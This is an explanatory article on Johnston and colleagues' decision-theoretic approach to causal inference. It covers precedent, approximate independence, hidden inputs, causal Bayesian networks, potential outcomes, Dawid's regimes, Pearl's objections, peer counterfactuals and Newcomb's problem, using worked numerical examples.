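In the graphs that remain, body mass index separates E from Y. The distribution of X given E and Z is a mechanism of its own. It shares no parameters with the distribution of E given Z, or with the distribution of Y, which no longer depends on E or Z once X is given. Independent mechanisms therefore justify ACC. (The online text of the article at one point lists these edges as running from X to Z and from X to E. That looks like a slip, because it contradicts the starting graph, and the distribution of X given E and Z is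 a mechanism only if the edges run into X.)

So the argument again relies on causal structure, but its premises do not include interventions. Johnston and colleagues point out that the principle of independent causal mechanisms and the rule for computing the effects of interventions are logically separate assumptions, although structural models usually include both. In the thesis, Johnston notes that the technical condition resembles assumptions that others use to infer the direction of causation from data, and speculates that precedent may offer another way to understand directed causal relationships.

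Some systems produce exact balances, though. A commenter on *Bayesian networks aren't necessarily causal* gives agentic systems under selection pressure as the central example of where to expect finely tuned parameters. A hospital, for example, could create a balance on purpose by accepting surgical patients only while their expected death rate stays at the regional average. In that case, the decision maker should not give the balance probability zero.

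### Approximate independence

The theorem requires exact independence, but finite data can show only that a dependence is too small to detect. Suppose 35% of the dietitian's clients reach a body mass index of 27 after surgery, instead of the 40% needed for an exact balance. Their death rate at 27 is then about 7.87%, compared with 8% for the surgeon's clients. A standard 5% test would need about 650,000 people at that index in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A study of 10,000 people would very probably miss it, even though a person who chose surgery would face a 10% risk of death.

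Small effects make this worse, because the difference between the groups is a product of two other differences. If surgery accounts for 0.1% of one group at 27 and 0.2% of the other, the death rates differ by only 0.004 percentage points. Surgery still has precedent, because precedent requires only a positive frequency. Exact independence would cover even such rare actions, but approximate independence provides hardly any evidence about them.

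The conclusion also depends on how common missing edges are. Suppose a hidden input that does affect mortality has a 2% chance of being masked to within the precision of the data. A decision maker who starts out 50% confident that the hidden input has no effect will reach 98% after finding no dependence, while one who starts at 1% will reach only about 34%. If they had found exact independence, both would have reached 100%. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge the general problem and cite a 2013 analysis by Uhler and colleagues, which found that accidental near-independences can be common in graphs with many edges. The volume-zero results don't help here, because a set of zero volume can still have many points close to it.

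Johnston and colleagues suggest two ways to strengthen the assumptions and leave open whether either would be enough. One is to model the joint distribution of the mechanisms explicitly, so that the decision maker can estimate the probability of a near-balance. The other is to limit how far acting can shift the distribution of (E, X). For example, if acting makes no hidden circumstance more than twice as common among people at a given body mass index, then mortality at that index can at most double. This guarantee is weak, but it doesn't depend on finding any independence.

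### Finding a suitable hidden input

The decision maker doesn't have to observe E or even say what it is, as long as some suitable E exists. Johnston and colleagues warn that it might be too optimistic to assume one exists whenever Z comes before X, X depends on Z, and Y is independent of Z given X. They explain the observed independence by assuming that missing edges are common. But then the edge from E to X may also be missing, in which case ACC has no justification.

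They return to the novelist example. Suppose that sales are independent of the writer's identity given genre, and that identity comes before genre. The observable variables then appear to meet the conditions. Suppose also that the hidden input is a marketing campaign, which half of all books get, regardless of genre or writer. Romances sell 10,000 copies on average with a campaign and 4,000 without, so they average 7,000 overall. Sales depend on marketing but are still independent of identity given genre, and this doesn't require a delicate balance.

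A standard causal model correctly predicts that under a perfect intervention on genre, which leaves marketing alone, the expected sales of a romance are 7,000. But the novelist's publisher may not promote romance, so the novelist would have to switch to one that runs no campaigns. With this side effect of the decision, the novelist should expect 4,000. Covariate shift (a change in circumstances that would have happened anyway) can have the same result, for instance if publishers everywhere have just cut their marketing budgets. Precedent holds in both cases, since plenty of romances in the data had no campaign. The theorem doesn't apply, because genre does not depend on the hidden input.

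The novelist can check in the data whether X depends on Z, but not whether X depends on E, because E is hidden. Making E more detailed doesn't secure the result either. If E describes only whether a reader would recognise the book as romance, precedent is plausible, but sales may respond differently to two books with the same E. If E contains the full text, the shared response is more plausible, but no new book has precedent. And the more E contains, the more likely some part of it, like marketing, has no effect on X. Johnston and colleagues suggest that a more fundamental theory might settle when a suitable E exists, but they don't attempt one.

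They propose instead to test the optimist's view on real data. A researcher would look for datasets in which Y is approximately independent of Z given X, Z and X are dependent, and there is good reason to think that Z is upstream of X, such as Z coming before X in time. Where reliable experimental data are also available, the researcher would check whether the distribution of Y given X is the same in both sets of data.

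This test can miss a failure unless the experiment lets people change X by the means they would ordinarily use. If a publisher assigned genres at random and changed nothing else, half of the romances would still get a campaign and average sales would still be 7,000. The observational and experimental data would agree, but the novelist who switched publishers would still sell 4,000 copies. A better experiment would randomly encourage some writers to try romance and leave each of them to find a publisher.

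## Causal Bayesian networks, potential outcomes and counterfactuals about agents

Some decision makers already have a causal model and want to know whether they can use it. In the thesis, Johnston shows how to translate two standard kinds, causal Bayesian networks and potential-outcomes models, into decision models. Both translations produce input-output pairs that satisfy CIIR, with some inputs hidden, but each needs a different extra assumption. An invented example with a headache and a tablet illustrates both.

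### Unrolling a network

A causal Bayesian network is a directed graph with a probability distribution and a rule for how that distribution changes under intervention. Let X be whether a person takes a tablet and Y whether their headache goes within an hour. X can affect Y, and a hidden variable U, the severity of the headache, affects both X and Y. Half of all headaches are severe. People take a tablet for 80% of severe headaches and 20% of mild ones.

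| Headache | Recovery with tablet | Recovery without tablet |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 70% |
| Severe | 50% | 20% |

In the data, 58% of people who took a tablet recovered (0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90%), compared with 60% of those who didn't. The tablet looks useless because people take it mostly for severe headaches. An intervention on X doesn't change the distribution of severity in the population, so the network predicts 70% recovery with the tablet and 45% without.

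This network describes a single headache. The decision maker has records of many past headaches and is about to treat a new one, so they need a model of the whole sequence. They can make one copy of the graph for each past headache, where nobody intervenes, and another for the new headache, where their choice sets X. Johnston calls this "unrolling" the model.

Unrolling also involves deciding what the copies have in common. For example, ignoring severity, the decision maker might think the recovery rate after a tablet is equally likely to be 30% or 70%. If all the copies share one unknown rate and eight of ten past users recovered, the forecast for the next user is about 70%. If each copy draws its own rate independently, the forecast stays at 50% however many people recover. Both sequences give the same probabilities for any single headache, so the original network doesn't determine which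 one to use.

*Confidence intervals for causal effects in sequential decision making* (Vovk and Wang, 2026) gives the tightest intervals when the data are independent observations of one causal diagram. The intervals are wider when people can choose interventions based on past data.

### Adding options to potential outcomes

In a potential-outcomes model, each person has an outcome for every possible treatment, but only one of these occurs. For example, Y(1) could represent whether a person's headache would go away if they took a tablet, and Y(0) whether it would go away if they didn't. The observed outcome is Y(1) if they take the tablet and Y(0) if they don't.

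Potential outcomes translate almost directly into CIIR. If the input is the triple (X, Y(0), Y(1)), the output is Y(0) when X = 0 and Y(1) when X = 1, and this rule is the same for everybody. The response function is therefore known in advance, and all the uncertainty is about the inputs.

Such a model usually starts with a list of people, so it already has a sequence. It still needs an assumption about how the decision maker's options relate to X, Y(0) and Y(1). The usual assumption is that the option "take the tablet" sets X = 1 and leaves the distribution of the potential outcomes as it is in the population, which again gives 70%. But a forgetful person might take the tablet only nine times out of ten after deciding to, which gives 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 45% = 67.5%. Someone who plans to take it with a bottle of wine may also change Y(1). The potential outcomes don't determine which of these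 options the decision maker has.

### What the hidden inputs do

The objection to CIIR for observable pairs was that the novelist had to ignore their own 999 books, given enough books by strangers. According to Johnston, both kinds of causal model avoid this problem because the pairs are not fully observable.

In the headache example, suppose a person has taken a tablet for each of their last four headaches and none of the headaches went away. If all of this person's headaches are equally severe, they are almost certainly severe, and the forecast chance that a tablet will relieve the next one is about 50% rather than 70%. No number of strangers' records can replace this evidence, because they don't show how severe this person's headaches are. The chance that a headache goes away, given its severity and whether a tablet was taken, is still the same for everyone.

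However, hiding an input helps only if the model allows a person's hidden inputs to resemble one another. If the unrolled network makes severity independent from one headache to the next, the four failures again add nothing once the strangers' data are large enough. The objection also applies in full to a graph with only X → Y and no hidden cause.

The hidden inputs also make learning harder, since the rates in the data (58% and 60%) are no longer the ones the decision maker needs. Estimating the right rates requires other evidence, such as a randomised trial. Johnston and colleagues note similarities between exchangeable potential outcomes and identical response functions, but leave a thorough comparison of the two approaches out of their 2025 article as beyond its scope.

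### Dawid's regimes and Pearl's objection

The closest relative of the decision model is Philip Dawid's approach, which *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* presents as "assisted decision-making". Dawid adds a variable F to the graph that marks the regime: idle when X arises naturally, 0 or 1 when somebody sets X to that value. Like Johnston's options, F has no probabilities. Causal assumptions become statements that some distribution is the same in every regime. For the tablet there are two:

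- Severity has the same distribution whether or not anybody intervenes: U ⊥ F.
- Recovery responds to tablet and severity in the same way in every regime: Y ⊥ F | (X, U).

A latent CIIR model keeps an equivalent of the assumption about recovery. Precedent replaces the assumption about severity with the weaker assumption that acting produces only combinations of tablet and severity that appear in the data.

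Dawid's approach also has close ties to potential outcomes. Richardson and Robins (2023), in *Potential outcome and decision theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, reformulate it to match their own graphs for potential outcomes. They also object that Dawid's diagrams can't distinguish a causal relationship from a spurious one produced by "fat hand" interventions, which disturb more than their target. Dawid (2024), in *Potential outcomes and decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, replies that the regimes stand for carefully described interventions, and that if someone really were considering a fat-hand intervention, the diagram would describe their problem correctly. This is close to Johnston's position. A novelist who has to change publisher to write romance is considering a fat-hand intervention, and needs a forecast for that option.

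Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, makes two objections to Dawid that also bear on Johnston. One is that someone who knows the subject must supply the causal direction, because the graphs X → Y and Y → X fit exactly the same data on X and Y. The graphs have different implications once the regime variable is added. X → Y implies that the distribution of Y given X is the same in every regime, while Y → X implies that intervening on X does not change the distribution of Y. Pearl thinks people store knowledge of the direction as a picture of which variable "listens to" which, and would find it hard to check if it were written as a list of independences.

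Dawid's reply, which shares the main title *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, largely accepts that causal assumptions are needed. Dawid starts from a graph that already includes the regimes, so that people can see and judge the assumptions. On this point the disagreement seems to be mostly about notation.

Johnston's precedent argument offers a partial solution. It uses an additional variable Z that affects X, such as whether there are tablets in the house. Z is independent of Y given X if X → Y and nothing else connects the variables, but generally not if Y → X. The data can therefore distinguish the two graphs. Under the theorem's other conditions, the decision maker can then infer, rather than assume, that the response of Y to X carries over to their own action.

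But they do have to assume that Z and the hidden input are upstream of X, that mechanisms are not precisely aligned, and that the response to the hidden input carries over from the data to their action. Pearl's claim that data alone are insufficient still holds, but a different kind of judgement is needed. "There were tablets in the house before anybody took one" is often easier to defend than "my taking one is an intervention".

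### Two machines with the same forecasts

Pearl also objects that a framework like Dawid's excludes counterfactuals. Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder, with association on the first rung, intervention on the second and counterfactuals on the third. A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in a particular case if somebody had acted differently, given what actually happened. Pearl argues that without counterfactuals one can't analyse the causes of a known effect, much of mediation (how an effect passes through intermediate variables), or personalised decisions.

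A decision model has the same limit. Suppose there are two sealed machines. On each, a player presses button 0 or button 1 (the choice A), the machine tosses a hidden fair coin U, and the player wins if the result Y is 1. In the first machine Y = U, so the choice doesn't affect the result. In the second Y = A xor U, which is 1 exactly when A and U differ, so switching buttons reverses the result.

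| | Y = U | Y = A xor U |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning with button 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Chance of winning with button 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Pressed 0 and won: result if they had pressed 1 | Win | Loss |

The two machines have identical kernels from options to outcomes, so an experiment that records only buttons and wins cannot distinguish them. In potential-outcome terms, Y(0) and Y(1) are always equal in one machine and always opposite in the other. Dawid argues that this kind of dependence between outcomes under different interventions is unknowable and irrelevant to predicting the effects of actions, but he accepts that potential outcomes seem unavoidable on the third rung.

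Opening the machine and adding the coin to the sample space makes the two kernels differ, because in the second machine the coin and the result disagree whenever the player presses button 1. But to conclude that the winner would have lost, one must still assume that the coin would have landed the same way. That is easy to accept for a coin, but for a patient, U stands for everything else that affects recovery. Dawid complains in his reply to Pearl that people who use structural models seldom justify holding exactly these variables fixed. Richardson and Robins make a related point about the independence of the error variables, which many users of Pearl's models assume. This assumption is untestable, and it lets them compute quantities that no randomised experiment on the observed variables could identify.

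None of this matters to a player deciding which button to press, because both buttons win half the time. It would matter to a court deciding whether somebody lost the prize because of the button. It could also matter to a doctor who thinks it worse to harm a patient who would have recovered than to fail to save one who wouldn't. That doctor's utilities depend on Y(0) and Y(1) together, so a decision model that includes only the actual outcome can't represent them.

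### Counterfactuals from peers

People also use "counterfactual" in a weaker sense, for what would follow from each action somebody could still take. In a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, Johnston proposed a theory of counterfactuals in this sense. The post responds to another writer's claim that counterfactuals make sense only from within a counterfactual perspective, which would mean that any account of what makes one counterfactual true has to assume others.

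Johnston's proposed solution follows De Finetti, who made sense of a coin's unknown chance of heads by looking at a sequence of tosses. Johnston tries to make sense of "if I do this, that will happen" by looking at a group of similar agents. An agent is a pair of one action and one consequence. A set of agents are peers if any two that take the same action get the same consequence. The counterfactual function for an agent is the map from actions to consequences defined by a set of its peers.

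The definition is deterministic, which Johnston admits is unreasonable but adopts for simplicity. It is also far too permissive, because it only restricts agents who took the same action, so any two who took different actions count as peers. The theory therefore depends on finding out who one's peers are before acting, and Johnston sketches a way to do this. Suppose I have pressed buttons 1 and 2 on a device, and a large group of people got the same results from them as I did. I might infer that they are my peers, and that button 3, which they have tried and I haven't, will do for me what it did for them.

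Johnston applies the theory to a version of Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts $1m in a closed box if it predicts that the player will take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. A second box contains $100, and the player may take either the closed box or both. We have watched many people play, and everyone who took only the closed box got $1m, while everyone who took both got $100.

Johnston considers several views about which of these people are our peers. It seems too sceptical to say that none are, since someone has usually tried an action before us and had the same experience. If our peers are the one-boxers when we take one box and the two-boxers when we take both, we get $1m in the first case and $100 in the second, which is the same as counting both groups as peers. The remaining possibility is that only one group are peers, whatever we do. Then we could take one box and find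 that our results matched the two-boxers', which would be very surprising. So the theory favours taking one box. Johnston suggests that it may amount to a frequentist version of evidential decision theory, which ranks actions by how good the news of having chosen them would be.

Two-boxers will not be satisfied, because the definition of peer counterfactuals excludes their main claim. They usually argue that the closed box is already full or empty, so a one-boxer who got $1m would have got $1,000,100 by taking both. But peer counterfactuals include only consequences that some agent actually experiences, and nobody in the crowd ever got $1,000,100.

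Ordinary medical cases are less clear-cut than Newcomb's problem. If every patient who got a prescription recovered and nobody else did, Johnston thinks a doctor should probably prescribe, unless there is reason to suspect a trick. But suppose that half the patients got the prescription, and that 75% of those recovered, compared with 25% of the rest. These patients can't all be peers, since some got the same treatment but had different results. Johnston suggests dividing them into classes with the same potential outcomes and then applying the usual potential-outcomes methods.

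That brings back the usual difficulties. If the treated and untreated patients have the same mix of classes, the drug saves between 50% and 75% of patients, and we can't narrow that range further from the data. If doctors choose whom to treat, the drug may do nothing, because they may have prescribed it to a group in which 75% would have recovered anyway.

### Circularity, and a hint of precedent

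In the comments, a reader worried that the circularity would return because real peers rarely face exactly the same situation. If my shirt is yellow and yours is red when we each play Newcomb's game, I may want to call us comparable because nothing would change if I wore red, but that is another counterfactual. Johnston replied that the definition refers only to what actually happens. He said shirt color matters when we judge who our peers are likely to be, which is a problem of induction.

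The reader then asked whether someone who wins $1m in Newcomb's problem is a peer of someone who finds $1m in a random box. Johnston answered that who counts as a peer depends on the variables chosen for actions and results. A judgement about peers is also like a prediction that one can later check against one's own result.

This seems to answer the objection that the definition is circular, but an agent takes only one action, so they can check only that part of the function. If I take one box and get $1m, I learn that I was like the other one-boxers, but nothing about how I would have done with both boxes. My confidence about the action I rejected rests entirely on induction from other people.

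Johnston was "far from convinced" by the theory and raised two further problems. The group of peers may contain only the agent, and then it defines no useful counterfactual. The agent also almost always knows more about their own reasons than about other people's. Someone else may have taken both boxes because the predictor secretly paid them $2m, while the agent would do it because an argument persuaded them. Even so, Johnston found it unreasonable for an agent to suppose they are so different from everybody else that they should take both boxes against a predictor with a perfect record.

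Johnston also found it plausible that some of these people were in one's own position, even if one can't tell which. This looks like an informal version of precedent, which requires the relevant cases to be somewhere in the data but not identified. The link is an inference, but it fits the remark by Johnston and colleagues that the consequences of one's own actions are special, though "not arbitrarily special".

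### Newcomb's problem as a decision model

Players of Newcomb's problem disagree about whether the prediction varies with the option. A decision model can represent either view, so it doesn't settle the problem by itself.

| Option | Prediction always matches the option | Closed box full with probability p, whatever the option |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | p × $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $100 | p × $1,000,000 + $100 |

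One-boxing yields $999,900 more than two-boxing if the prediction always matches the choice, and $100 less if the prediction is fixed. Both cases correspond to valid kernels. A kernel in which the prediction varies with the option need not mean that choosing affects the past, since it represents only what the decision maker expects under each option. A player who is unsure which kernel to use and wants to maximise expected money should take one box if they assign a probability above 1 in 10,000 to the kernel in which the prediction matches.

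Schwarz describes a similar diagnosis by Meek and Glymour, who held that evidential and causal decision theorists disagree about whether the act counts as an intervention, not about how to choose rationally. If the choice is an intervention, it does not change the prediction, which gives the kernel with a fixed prediction.

Johnston doesn't apply precedent to this problem, but it supports taking one box if the hidden input is the prediction and the predictor's record is perfect. In that case, nobody in the data has taken both boxes with the closed one full, or taken one box and found it empty. Any kernel with a fixed prediction gives positive probability to at least one of these outcomes under some option, so precedent rules it out. A committed two-boxer can reply that they reject precedent, since they believe they could be the first to leave with $1,000,100. And if the predictor has been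 wrong even 1% of the time in each direction, all four combinations of choice and contents are in the data, and precedent again allows both kernels.
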